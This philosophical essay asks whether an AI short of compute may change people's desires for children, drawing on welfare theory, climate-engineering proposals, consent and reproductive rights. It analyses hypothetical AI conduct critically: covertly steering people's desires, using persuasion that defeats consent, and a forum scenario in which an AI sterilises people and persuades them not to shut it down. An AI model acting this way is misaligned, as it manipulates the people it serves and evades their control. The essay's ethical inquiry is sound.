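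Editing uploads is more speculative, because uploads don't exist. If they did, an AI might be able to change a person's desire for children without understanding how the brain represents it. The AI could copy the person, alter the copy, ask how many children it wanted, and repeat this until a change worked. The change would not wear off as a drug's effects do, and the AI could apply what it had learned to other minds. Uploads could multiply far faster than biological people, so they might be both the population most likely to strain an AI's resources and the one whose desires were easiest to change.

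## Is anyone worse off if the changed desires are satisfied?

Suppose Clara wanted three children, an AI changed her so that she wants none, and she is now content without them. Whether she is worse off depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. She would have had the family she wanted if there was enough compute for the children, but if not, she would have spent her life wanting children she couldn't have. People who find the change disturbing are probably comparing her current life with the one in which she has the children, while an AI short of compute would compare it with the one in which she wants them and can't have them.

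### What makes a life go well

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorts theories of welfare into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

If hedonism is true, it doesn't matter where Clara's desires came from. She is worse off only if life with her children would have been happier than her current life. If the alternative was years of longing, she is better off. Parfit describes a version of hedonism that ranks experiences by how much a person wants them. Sigmund Freud, near death, refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric, so on this version thinking in torment was better for him. This version still gives no weight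 to Clara's earlier desires, because she wants the experiences she is having now.

Parfit's examples of good things on an objective list include having children and being a good parent, gaining knowledge, and developing one's abilities. His examples of bad things include being manipulated or deceived. On this view, Clara has missed a good and, if the AI manipulated her, has also suffered an evil. If she would otherwise have wanted children and not had them, any manipulation still counts against the change, though her relief from longing may count in its favor.

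But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and the list applies to everyone. If not having children makes Clara's life worse, it also makes life worse for a woman who never wanted any. An AI might also make up for the loss with other items on the list, for example by helping Clara become a fine mathematician in the time she would have spent on her family.

Desire theories can be just as hard to accept. Parfit uses John Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. If he knows all the facts and still prefers counting, a desire theory can imply that counting is best for him. An AI looking for desires that take few resources to satisfy would have reason to favor desires like his.

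Under desire theories, whether Clara is worse off depends largely on which of her desires count. Suppose she has a desire of strength 10 to have three children, and the AI replaces it with an equally strong desire for a life without children.

| What counts | Keeps the desire, has three children | Keeps the desire, has none | Changed, has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The desire she ends up with | 10 | −10 | 10 |
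| The desire she ends up with, but only if frustrated | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| The desire she started with | 10 | −10 | −10 |

If only the desire Clara ends up with counts, changing her desire is as good for her as having the children. If only her original desire counts, the change is much worse than having the children but no worse than going without them. On this second view, her welfare gives an AI no reason to deny her children and leave her desire intact rather than remove the desire, unless she has another desire that the change would frustrate. She may have one. If she also wished, with a strength of 2, that nobody would tamper with her mind, the change would score −12 and going without would score −8.

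Both of Clara's desires might count. Parfit discusses a theory that counts all of people's desires about their own lives, including past ones. On this theory, an exile who wanted above all to be a successful parent has a worse life if his mistakes ruin his children's lives, even if he never finds out, and even if the ruin comes after his death. Clara's old desire could similarly stay frustrated after she has stopped feeling it. Her score would then be 10 − 10 = 0, between the family and the disappointment. But people drop desires all the time, and a contented doctor who wanted to drive trains at the age of six has hardly had a worse life because that desire went unsatisfied.

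An AI could also remove Clara's desire without replacing it. She would then score 0, which is still better than −10. If the AI did this with every desire that took much compute to satisfy, she might end up wanting very little. Tully argues in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* that no version of the desire theory can deal acceptably with the loss of desires in depression. Someone who has stopped wanting things has few frustrated desires, but most people wouldn't call them well off.

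### Zinke's machine

Zinke assumes preference utilitarianism and asks whether it matters how people's preferences and the world come to match. Zinke calls the view that only changes to the world count "radical world-directed utilitarianism". The opposite view, that only changes to preferences count, can be ruled out because it would be absurd to ignore an easy way of giving people what they want. Zinke defends a liberal view that allows either method.

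The argument for the liberal view rests on examples. A teenager longs to be a pop star, but her voice is terrible and lessons won't help. Since her parents can't satisfy this desire, they would do well to interest her in painting or sports. The honeymoon couple who want different destinations are similar, since no trip they can afford would satisfy both of them. Anyone who insists on serving only existing preferences has to explain why those take priority over preferences people could come to have. Zinke finds "preference satisfaction is good" intuitively appealing in a way that "the satisfaction of existing preferences is good" is not.

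Clara's wish to go on wanting children would not stop an AI that held the liberal view from changing her desire for children, because the AI could remove that wish first. If she had an endless series of wishes, each a wish to keep the one before it, Zinke answers that the AI could change them all at once.

Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine. It deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person passionately wants it to be even. Once everyone is plugged in, everyone wants the same thing, and total satisfaction is as high as it can be for that population. The liberal view implies that people have a duty to plug in themselves and everyone else.

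Zinke finds this hard to accept, even if the machine may only alter existing preferences and not add new ones. This objection appeals to intuition, and Zinke tells readers who don't share the intuition that the rest of the paper will not interest them. The machine would be ideal for an AI trying to save compute, because the AI would only have to keep the machine's users alive to satisfy them.

Zinke suggests a Preference Principle to avoid the machine while keeping the verdicts on the pop star and the honeymoon. Under this principle, people's actual preferences should be satisfied first, and changed only if satisfying them is impossible. This protects Clara while there is enough compute for her children, but much less when compute is scarce, because her desire then looks like the teenager's. It is also unclear what counts as impossible. If ten people want three children each and there is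 only enough compute for ten children in total, any one of them could still have three, so the principle doesn't settle whose desires to change. An AI could also make people's preferences impossible to satisfy by reserving most of the compute for other projects.

Zinke worries that a preference utilitarian has no grounds for adopting the principle. The natural reasons for it are that people should shape their own preferences, or that changing those preferences threatens their autonomy or identity. These reasons have no obvious place in a theory on which only total satisfaction matters. Zinke fears that most variants of the principle face the same problem. That seems right as long as gaining a new, satisfied desire makes a person better off, so a defender of preference utilitarianism might try denying that it does.

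### Do new satisfied desires make anyone better off?

Parfit's best-known example against counting changed desires toward well-being involves an addictive drug. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with it. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can always satisfy at once from an ample supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful if you get the drug within an hour. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret becoming one.

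On a theory that adds up all of a person's desires, this drug makes your life better. Even if each morning's desire counted for only 1 and your wish not to be an addict for 100, the total would be positive after 101 mornings. Parfit finds that implausible. Ignoring desires that people would rather not have doesn't solve the problem, because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for it to stop, and agony is clearly bad. Parfit instead counts only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the first injection, your global preference is to be free of the drug.

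Clara's case differs because she has no regrets. If the AI had removed her day-to-day longing for a family but left her global preference for a life that included one, she would be worse off under Parfit's theory. A thorough AI would change that preference too, and she would look back on her life and approve of it.

Rawls had objected that anyone who values satisfaction must be ready to drop old attachments whenever new ones promise more of it. The philosopher Brian Barry replied that it is good for people to get what they actually want, but that there is nothing good about creating wants in order to satisfy them. In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) calls Barry's view reactive and the view Rawls attacked proactive.

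Dietz finds good arguments for both the reactive and the proactive view. Christoph Fehige asks whether we do Kate a favour if we paint a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and give her a pill that makes her wish it were red. Most people would probably say no, which supports the reactive view. Connie Rosati adds that what is good for a person should suit that person, whereas someone who acquires new concerns through hypnosis or brain surgery "has been made to fit them". On the other hand, introducing a friend to a dish or hobby they come to love seems to benefit them, which supports the proactive view. That view also explains more easily why death is bad for a newborn baby, who has no desires about the distant future.

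### Repairs to the desire theory and what they cost

The simplest way to make a desire theory reactive is to count only the desires a person has now. When the AI decides whether to change Clara, she wants children and does not yet want to be childless, so the change would be bad for her if she could have had them. But this view also implies that saving for old age does a young person no good if they don't yet care about their old age. It makes the same life better or worse depending on when someone judges it. Dietz adds the case of a bystander who knows that a hypnotist is about to make someone want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Ordering the book for that person before they want it surely benefits them.

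Another repair counts only informed desires, meaning those a person would have after thinking carefully and calmly with all the relevant facts. This would exclude Clara's new desire if the AI had put her off parenthood by lying about it, but not if it had edited her desire directly, because she might not be missing any facts. Dietz points out that if a theory counts the desires an informed Clara would have had before the change, it is again counting only present desires. If it counts the desires an informed Clara would have after the change, there is no reason to expect the new desire to disappear.

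A theory could instead discount desires that have the wrong kind of cause. The usual candidates are adaptive preferences, and the standard example is the fox who can't reach the grapes, tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the political theorist Jon Elster thought people adapt in this way without being aware of it, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* notes that Elster's complaint was that such preferences are not autonomous.

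Clara is not quite like the fox, because an AI, not her own mind, changed what she wants. But an AI could get a similar result by making children unobtainable and waiting for people to adapt. Ideal family size rose in Chinese cities when the two-child policy began, which suggests that limits can have some effect on how many children people want. Rationing and changing desires may therefore be harder to separate in practice than in theory.

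Martha Nussbaum also criticises adaptive preferences, but on different grounds from Elster's. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum’s Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) argues that her account depends on perfectionism, roughly the view that some ways of living are better than others whatever people want. On an account like that, Clara's contentment is suspect because of what she lacks, not because of how she became content. This condemns the change, but it brings back an objective list.

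Discounting every adaptive preference would go too far. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many are fully rational and worth pursuing. It uses the person's own appraisal to tell the good ones from the bad. A couple who can afford only one child, come to want only one, and on reflection are happy with that don't seem to be making a mistake. But an AI that could change Clara's desires could probably also change how she appraised them.

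A nastier consequence is that if Clara's wish to be childless doesn't count because of its origin, forcing three children on her wouldn't harm her by frustrating that wish. Dietz thinks that once someone has a desire, even one from a hypnotist, satisfying it makes the person better off. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a theory that counts all actual desires, including those that advertisers or others artificially arouse. This theory avoids the consequence but gives no special protection to the desires Clara had first.

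Fehige's own view, antifrustrationism, is that a frustrated desire is bad but a satisfied one is no better than no desire at all. On this view, Parfit's drug does you no good, because each morning's injection only satisfies a desire that the drug created. Nor could an AI make up for tampering with Clara by giving her a thousand desires that are easy to satisfy.

As the table shows, though, antifrustrationism favours changing Clara if she would otherwise go without children, unless her wish to be left alone is strong enough to outweigh the frustration. So it protects people from an AI that adds satisfied desires but not from one that removes frustrated ones, and the AI saves compute by removing them. Fehige also accepts the bleak implication that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person than never having existed, and that a life with a single frustrated desire is worse.

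In *Absent Desires*, Handfield (2011) proposes the less bleak view that having a satisfied desire and not having the desire are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. On this view, replacing Clara's satisfied wish for children with no such wish needn't make her better or worse off. This may be right, but it gives an AI little guidance.

Dietz's most promising repair makes welfare depend on who is deciding. A new desire doesn't count for an agent whose present choice determines whether that desire exists, but it counts for everyone else. The AI therefore could not justify changing Clara's desires by the satisfaction she would get from the new one. Once she had the new desire, the AI would have to count it, because its later choices would no longer determine whether she acquired it.

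Dietz doesn't think this works either, because there would be no single answer to how well Clara's life was going. A neighbour with no control over the AI could correctly regard the change as good for Clara. Clara could too, in advance, if she had no say in it. The AI would then be denying her something she was right to see as a benefit.

Dale Dorsey tries to avoid these problems by separating what is good for people from what they have reason to do. In a case adapted from Richard Arneson, an athlete with Olympic ambitions and mixed prospects can take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey grants that the pill would increase the athlete's welfare, but says the athlete has no reason to take it, since his reasons come from what he wants independently of taking it. Dorsey calls settling for shuffleboard a terrible tragedy. Dietz replies that if settling is a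 tragedy, the pill surely makes the athlete worse off, and if the pill makes him better off, it is hard to see why that gives him no reason to take it.

Dietz allows that an agent could still have reasons to leave someone's desires alone that don't depend on welfare, such as respect for autonomy. The agent would have to weigh those reasons against the gain in welfare. So in Clara's case, the objection to the change may have to be about consent rather than harm.

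### Which Clara should decide?

Before the change, Clara would have hated the idea, and now she is glad of it. Her being glad isn't enough to show that she is better off, even though she is the one who has to live with the result. Parfit shows why with an example. Suppose you can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and you would be glad of whichever you chose. If being glad afterwards proved that a choice was better, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit suggests comparing how strong the preferences would be. By that test, if you would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, staying at home is better.

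Parents often come to value their children above almost everything else, so by this test Clara would probably have been better off with the children than mildly content without them. But an AI able to change her desires could presumably make her more than mildly content.

Having children would have changed Clara too. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also changes who they are. Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* that tasting a durian for the first time only teaches people something new, while having a child can do both. So Clara originally wanted something she didn't fully understand, and experiencing it might have changed that desire. This weakens the case for letting her earlier self judge whether she is worse off, but it hardly justifies leaving that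 judgment to a self that an AI designed.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them and should give weight to the values of each. Future selves' values count because those selves will live with the results. Past selves' values may also count if those selves made sacrifices, as Clara would have if she had spent ten years saving for a family.

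Randell describes the calculation as a weighted sum. Say the earlier Clara gets weight w and the later Clara gets 1 − w, and both rate outcomes from 0 to 10. If compute is scarce and the AI leaves her alone, she has one child, which both selves rate at 4. If the AI changes her, she has none, which the earlier self rates at 0 and the later self at 10. The change has the higher score when

10 × (1 − w) > 4

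which is true whenever w is below 0.6. With equal weights, the change wins. If there were enough compute for three children, both selves would rate that outcome at 10, and leaving her alone would win for any positive w. Pettigrew lets the present self give its own values a bit more weight but doesn't say exactly how much, so the scarce case could go either way.

Randell questions whether numbers like these are reliable. Pettigrew measures how much people value an outcome by the gambles they would accept. If the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0, and someone would be equally happy with a middling outcome for certain or a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the middling outcome is worth 7.5. Randell argues that this method fails for experiences whose value lies partly in their risks. A mountaineer wouldn't value a perfectly safe Everest in the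 same way, and something similar may be true of becoming a parent.

Pettigrew's proposal also concerns people who choose for themselves. An AI is not one of Clara's selves, and it can decide what her later self will value. If it could make that self rate a childless life at 100 instead of 10, the earlier self would need more than 96% of the weight to prevent the change. Giving weight to the later self's values makes sense only if whoever chooses between the outcomes can't also choose those values.

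### Creating people who want less

An AI could leave Clara and everyone else alone and create new people whose desires take little compute to satisfy. Nobody's desires would change, so nobody's earlier self could complain. The new people couldn't easily complain either. For example, a digital mind that wants only for the stars to go on existing would not have been better off with richer desires, because a mind with those desires would have been somebody else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, the difficulty of explaining how an act can wrong someone whose life is worth living and who would not otherwise have existed.

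Existing people could still be worse off. The new minds use compute that might have gone to Clara's children, and the new minds might themselves be her children. If Clara wanted to raise children who would lead full lives and have families of their own, and the AI gave her children who wanted neither, one of her strongest desires about her own life might be frustrated. Parfit's example of the exiled parent suggests this could be bad for her even if she never found out.

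Someone who wants to maximise total satisfaction has a reason to prefer people who want less, because the same hardware can hold more of them. Zinke notes that even the preference adjustment machine could raise the total further by creating new people. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer objects that total utilitarianism could require enormous sacrifices from everyone now alive so that 10⁴⁰ happy people exist in the far future, even if 10²⁰ would have existed otherwise. Pummer rejects any view on which we must create people just because they would be happy.

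If Pummer is right, an AI has no duty to fill its hardware with easily satisfied minds at Clara's expense. That leaves open which minds it should create if it creates some anyway. On Fehige's view, it would be better to create the ones that are easiest to satisfy, because they are the least likely to have frustrated desires, though creating nobody would be at least as good.

An objective list theory of welfare gives the best grounds for preferring people with richer desires, since lives with knowledge, achievement and love contain more of the goods on the list. But those lives might need much more compute. If a rich life is worth 50 and takes 100 units of compute, while a simple one is worth 1 and takes 1 unit, then 1,000 units could support ten rich lives worth 500 in total or 1,000 simple lives worth 1,000. Anyone who still prefers the ten rich lives has to reject judging outcomes by the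 total value of the lives in them.

Parfit makes the same point about a single life. Someone could have fifty years of great happiness and achievement, or an endless life that was always barely worth living. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually has more value, but Parfit thinks the fifty years are clearly better. An upload could face a similar choice if an AI offered it either a short life with everything it wanted or a very long one with a few small pleasures a day.

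Babies fall between Clara and minds that don't exist yet, because they exist but have no desires about family size for an AI to change. All parents influence what their children will want, so it can't be wrong in itself to shape desires before they form. Yet in Arenberg and colleagues' model, a slight change in how many daughters keep their mothers' taste for large families determines whether the population grows or shrinks. An AI that helped raise children could therefore do most of what it might want to do to Clara without frustrating any desire the children had ever had.

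## May desires be changed because resources are scarce?

Suppose a surgeon removing Clara's appendix also corrects her short sight without asking. She is better off, but she can still complain that the decision was hers to make. An AI that changed her desires could wrong her in the same way, even if it left her no worse off. Philosophers who have asked whether a shortage could justify altering people have mostly been thinking about the climate.

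### Engineering people to save the climate

In *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) suggested altering people biologically so that they would do less damage to the climate, but only as an idea that deserves consideration. *Is gene editing ethical?* (2019) reports that Liao does not endorse any of the paper's examples, which were meant to start a discussion.

One example is inducing an aversion to red meat. Livestock produce 18% of greenhouse gas emissions, by the lower of two estimates, and many people who would like to eat less meat lack the willpower. A skin patch might prime the immune system against proteins found in cattle, so that eating beef would make the wearer feel ill. Another is making people smaller. If Americans were 15 centimetres shorter on average, men would weigh 23% less and need 15% less energy at rest, while women would weigh 25% less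 and need 18% less energy. Parents could choose embryos likely to grow into shorter adults, or doctors could give children hormones that stop growth early.

The proposal also includes using drugs that improve thinking to lower birth rates. Liao and colleagues point out that birth rates are lower where women have better access to education, and that American women with low cognitive ability are more likely to have a child before 18. This is weak evidence that such a drug would change how many children anyone wants, since having a first child early is different from wanting many children.

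Smaller bodies would reduce what each person uses without changing their desires. The meat patch changes a desire, but one that its users already want to lose. The thinking drug is closest to what an AI might do to Clara, because people would take it for other reasons and might end up wanting fewer children.

The main argument for considering such measures is that they look safer than geoengineering. Liao and colleagues assume that recycling, carbon taxes and the like will not be enough. Some experts therefore take geoengineering seriously. A mistake in a scheme such as putting mirrors in space could harm the whole planet, whereas the changes to people would be limited to volunteers and use medical methods that doctors already understand.

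Liao and colleagues also argue that changing people could increase their freedom. If every family had a fixed emissions allowance, enough for two children, parents who accepted smaller children might be able to have more of them. By their own figures, the gain would be modest. If emissions fell in line with the body's energy needs, an allowance for two children of ordinary size would cover about 2.4 small ones. To have three, parents would need children who each used a third less. They also hoped that better thinking might lower Chinese birth rates enough for the government to relax its one-child policy, so they saw changing people as a way to avoid coercion.

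Many people would find this absurd, and Liao and colleagues suspect that the reaction is partly a bias towards the status quo. They imagine offering our pre-industrial ancestors a choice of three worlds: nine billion smaller people living sustainably, nine billion people of ordinary size living unsustainably, or six billion people of ordinary size living sustainably. The ancestors might well choose the first. But they would be choosing for other people, and their approval would not mean that the people who had to be smaller had consented.

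### Would it have to be compulsory?

Liao and colleagues insist that people should be free to refuse, though governments might offer tax breaks or free health care to those who accept. *A Small Solution for a Big Problem?* (2012), a post on BMJ's Journal of Medical Ethics blog, argues that this position may be unstable. If climate change is as serious as experts think, letting people opt out may be irresponsible. Parents who chose to have a short child would also put that child at a disadvantage unless everyone had to do the same.

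*Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas* turns this doubt into a formal argument. Suppose everyone in a group gains x if at least m of them accept some modification, and each person who accepts it loses p. In a group of 100, let m = 90, x = 10 and p = 3. If 95 others accept, someone who joins them gets 7 and someone who refuses gets 10. If only 50 others accept, joining gives −3 and refusing gives 0. Refusing is better in both cases, and joining is better only for someone whose choice brings the total to exactly 90. So only compulsion reliably avoids both the unfair outcome, in which enough people volunteer and the rest benefit from their sacrifice, and the futile one, in which too few volunteer and the sacrifice achieves nothing.

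Changing desires would weaken the complaint about fairness, because someone who no longer wants a third child doesn't miss having one. But it would make the scheme less effective in the long run, because the families of people who refused the change could restart population growth.

An AI that allocated compute could avoid this choice by making parents support their children from their own share. It would then need neither volunteers nor compulsory changes to anyone's mind. This resembles the BMJ post's preferred remedy for climate change, which is to make the price of goods reflect the damage they do.

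The philosopher Zwarthoed objects, in *On the limited appeal of human engineering as a response to climate change*, that if all that matters is limiting climate change, nothing rules out underfeeding children. Underfeeding also makes them shorter and costs almost nothing, but it damages their brains. The objection seems a little unfair to Liao and colleagues, who suggest that parents may alter a child only if the change is good for the child on the whole, but it is a reasonable warning about an AI whose only aim is to save compute. Zwarthoed also worries that financial incentives would mostly persuade the poor.

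Zwarthoed finally suggests that we might start by teaching children to be more frugal. This too would change people's desires in order to save resources. Few people would object to it as strongly as they would to a pill, so the method must matter as well as the aim.

Fanciullo, in *Human Enhancement and the Proper Response to Climate Change*, is more sympathetic to the original proposal. He argues that changes in behaviour and markets could solve the problem if people were willing to adopt enough of them, so the obstacle is unwillingness. In his view, the most promising modifications would reduce emissions and be ones people had their own reasons to want. He draws on a definition of enhancement as any change to people's biology or psychology that improves their chances of a good life in their circumstances.

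By that definition, removing Clara's desire for children might count as an enhancement if there were too little compute for her to have any. But the definition takes her circumstances as given, and an AI that allocated the compute would have created some of them.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

In *1. Premise one*, the first in a series of posts on how AI might affect human values, Ammann (2023) claims that those values are malleable. A related workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. In this account, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about. Asking whether the new values are better doesn't settle the question, because the answer may depend on whether one judges by the old values or the new ones.

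Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he appreciates jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever a video site recommends and becomes obsessed with jazz. Daniel's change seems fine, Elsa's does not, and Finley's is somewhere in between. The difference is how much each of them directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

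This test can't require that every change be reversible. Becoming a parent often changes what people value, and nobody can go back to never having had a child. A drawback of the test is that it would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless people had some real control over what the button did to them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose further conditions: people should endorse the direction of change on reflection, the change should rest on sound information, and limits should prevent manipulation. They also review evidence that people partly form their preferences by acting, talking with others and using tools. Even asking people what they want can affect the answer. An AI that deals with people every day will therefore influence their desires whether or not it tries to, so it can't meet objections merely by promising to have no effect.

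Suppose an AI wants Clara to settle for one child instead of three. It could explain that compute is scarce and show her what other families would lose if she had three. If what it tells her is true and complete, and she can question it and take her time, her change of mind seems legitimate. Argument also has the advantage that if Clara wants fewer children because compute is scarce, she has a reason to want more again when the shortage ends.

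The AI could instead offer her extra compute if she stops at one child. At first this leaves her desire unchanged, and she knows what she is giving up. How free her choice is depends on what happens if she refuses. If she would still have enough compute for a good life, she can easily turn the offer down. If she would have barely enough to go on running, the offer is more like a threat. Offering her compute to have the desire itself removed would need to meet a higher standard, because afterwards she might never want to end the bargain.

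Third, the AI could fill Clara's days with stories about exhausted parents and introduce her to contented childless friends, without telling her why. The stories could all be true and the friends sincere, but Clara can't direct or stop a process she doesn't know about. This makes it illegitimate, even if an open argument would have convinced her. Brazil's soap opera writers also influenced viewers without asking them. But the AI has a goal and would try another approach if Clara resisted the first, so her resistance would protect her much less than a viewer's would.

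Finally, the AI could alter Clara's brain. Doing so without her permission is the clearest case of an illegitimate change, but altering a brain directly isn't always wrong. People who use appetite drugs, for example, have chosen them and can stop. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2014) argue that the capacity to reason can contribute significantly to autonomy, so an intervention that improved it might give someone more control over their life. But removing Clara's desire for children doesn't help her think about whether to have them. And because she didn't give up the desire for a reason of her own, she won't take it up again when the reason for removing it no longer applies.

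### When the adviser can win any argument

Argument compared favorably with the other methods because Clara could question what she heard. But a superintelligence might argue so much better than she could that her agreement would be little evidence that the change was good for her.

Suppose a change is equally likely to be good or bad for Clara. With an ordinary adviser, she would agree to it 80% of the time if it were good for her and 20% of the time if it were bad, so her agreement raises the probability that it is good from 50% to 80%. A far more persuasive adviser could win her agreement 99% of the time if the change were good and 98% of the time if it were bad. Her agreement would then raise the probability only to about 50.3%, even though she would feel just as sure as with the ordinary adviser.

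Consent is more than evidence. Adults may make bad decisions about their own lives, and a patient can agree to an operation without understanding everything the surgeon knows. But an ordinary surgeon couldn't have persuaded the patient to accept whatever operation the surgeon chose. If an AI can get Clara to agree to have either one child or five, it has in effect made the decision, and asking her adds little.

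An AI could cause this problem without lying, because carefully selected true facts can persuade too. It could also cause it with good intentions, by using the same skill while sincerely believing the change was best for her. The language models that researchers have tested are far less persuasive than this, so their users can still give meaningful consent to many things.

Consent would mean more if it came before any persuasion. If Clara had long wished to be free of her desire for children and asked the AI for help, her request would be good evidence of what she wanted, unless the AI had arranged her life so that she would ask. If the AI raised the subject itself, it would have a much weaker claim to have her permission.

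### Refusing people children or changing what they want

If the AI limits births openly, Clara goes on wanting children she can't have. That seems harsher than changing her desire, but she knows that she has lost something and who is responsible. She can argue that the AI has overestimated the shortage or is keeping too much compute for its own projects, and other people can check whether she is right. If the AI removes her desire instead, it also removes her reason to complain, and an inspector who asked whether people had all the children they wanted would find nothing wrong.

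Limits are also easier to reverse than changes to desires. When an AI lifts a limit on births, people who still want children can have them. If it has permanently changed their desires, having more compute later won't bring those desires back, and few people will ask it to restore a desire they no longer have.

The case for changing the desire is still serious. Couples who can't conceive sometimes seek help to stop longing for a child, and it would be cruel to tell them to keep longing as a protest. If the shortage is real and permanent, a painless change might be kinder than lifelong frustration, which might last forever for people who never die.

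A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that each year of wanting a child in vain costs Clara 1, that having the child is worth 30 to her, and that having no child and not wanting one is worth 0. (Some theories of welfare would reject that last figure.) If the AI limits births for ten years and then has enough compute, she scores −10 + 30 = 20. If the shortage lasts for the remaining 60 years of her life, she scores −60. A permanent change of desire gives her 0 either way. If q is the probability that the shortage ends after ten years, the limit is better for her when

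20q − 60(1 − q) > 0

which is true when q is above 75%. If she had a thousand years left to live, q would have to be above 98%. So a long life makes permanent frustration much worse, and strengthens the case for changing her.

A temporary change could do better than either. *Voluntary Human Engineering* distinguishes permanent modifications from stable ones, such as a prosthetic limb, which last until someone reverses them, and unstable ones, such as a memory-enhancing drug, which wear off by themselves. With an unstable change, Clara's desire could fade for ten years and then return. If compute had become available by then, she would score 30. If not, she could decide whether to suppress the desire again, and she would have that choice each time it returned. A stable change would be less safe, because somebody would have to reverse it and Clara might have no wish to ask.

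All this supports offering Clara the change, not imposing it. She might prefer to keep the desire and bear the frustration, just as Freud preferred pain to a clouded mind. The offer is also much less generous if the AI caused the shortage, just as a landlord who turns off the heating does the tenants no kindness by giving them pills that stop them feeling cold.

If the AI ignored Clara's objections, it would be wronging her, and making her content would only hide the wrong. This is true even if nobody has the power to make the AI listen, in which case her ability to object may bring her little besides frustration.

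### What reproductive rights protect

International documents recognise a right to decide about having children. In the 1968 Proclamation of Tehran, a United Nations conference declared that parents have a basic human right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and how far apart. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women requires states to give women and men the same right to make these decisions, along with the information and means to carry them out. The programme governments agreed in Cairo in 1994 extends the right to all couples and individuals, and includes the right to make these decisions free of discrimination, coercion and violence.

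These documents count strongly against compulsory limits on births. Conklin (2023) notes in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* that critics have condemned India's mass sterilisation programme of the 1970s and China's one-child policy as attacks on women's reproductive autonomy. The documents are much less clear about changing desires. If an AI edited Clara's mind and then left her free to have children, nothing outward would stop her from exercising the right, but she would choose to have none.

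Editing her mind does not seem to respect her rights better than an open limit does. The governments that agreed to these documents had seen states force people not to have children, but no state could directly delete the desire for children. The word "freely" seems to rule out a decision someone else has installed in a person's brain, and the right to information counts against covert persuasion. This reading extends the documents to a case their drafters had no reason to consider.

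The right also has limits that matter when resources are short. It is a right to decide "responsibly", and the Cairo programme asks people to consider the needs of their living and future children and their responsibilities to the community. That leaves room to argue openly about how many children a society can support. Conklin also cites three philosophers who argue that lowering birth rates without coercion is among the most effective justifiable responses to climate change. Requiring parents to support children from a fair share of compute might be compatible with the right, but giving people too little to ever support a child would leave the right with almost no value.

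The documents also leave open what uploads may do. A right to choose the number and spacing of one's children was written for people who take years to raise a family, and it is far from obvious that it covers making a million copies of oneself in an afternoon.

### Can people consent to it one step at a time?

A 2026 forum discussion of a draft constitution for AI examined the limits of consent. Such a constitution describes how an AI should behave, and developers can use it to train the AI. Under the draft, the AI was to see itself as something humanity had made to serve human interests, much as beavers build dams.

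A critic proposed a plan that such an AI might follow. It would make everyone immortal but sterile, and persuade them not to shut it down because they needed it to solve the fertility problem. It would then produce genetically improved children whose preferences were easier to satisfy and who had no clear family ties.

The draft's writer replied that the plan plainly broke the rules, because most people care about having descendants, the plan would leave them with none, and sterilising people against their will is a crime against humanity. The critic answered that the new children would still be human, and that the AI might not need to sterilise anyone if these children could outcompete everyone else. A superintelligence might also persuade many people not to have children, since some people already favour voluntary extinction.

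The critic then asked Anthropic's AI model Claude about the draft. Claude agreed that the draft ruled out the original plan, but described a slower way to reach much the same result without force or deception. In this scenario, people ask an AI to help them have children, and it does. Couples ask which embryos are healthiest and follow its advice. People live longer and have fewer children, later in life. After three or four generations, whatever traits the AI's recommendations favoured, such as being less aggressive or easier to cooperate with, have become more common. Family networks have also weakened, though the AI never intended this.

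The draft's writer thought this version might be acceptable because it sounded like people choosing, with an AI's help, to improve their own emotional intelligence, which many supporters of human enhancement would welcome. But the writer still worried about an AI that follows human values while also changing them, and had no full solution. The draft said people should stay able to live as hunter-gatherers, farmers or industrial workers in case civilisation collapsed, which would limit how far anyone could simplify their desires.

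The slow version is clearly better than the first, because nobody is forcibly sterilized. It is harder to say whether the parents' consent justifies the result. Suppose parents in each generation follow advice about embryos, and as a result their children want 0.04 fewer children on average than their parents did. No family would notice, but after three generations the average would fall from 2.1 children per couple to 1.98, which is low enough to keep a population of people who never die from growing without limit. Nobody would have agreed to end humanity's growth, because each couple agreed only to have a healthy baby.

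If the AI chose its recommendations partly to bring about that result and didn't say so, it was covertly persuading people over a century, and the parents hadn't consented to that. If it only ranked embryos by what parents asked for, and the desire for smaller families was an accidental side effect, this looks more like the unplanned changes every society goes through. The AI should still warn people once it notices the trend, because they can't object to an effect that only the AI can see.

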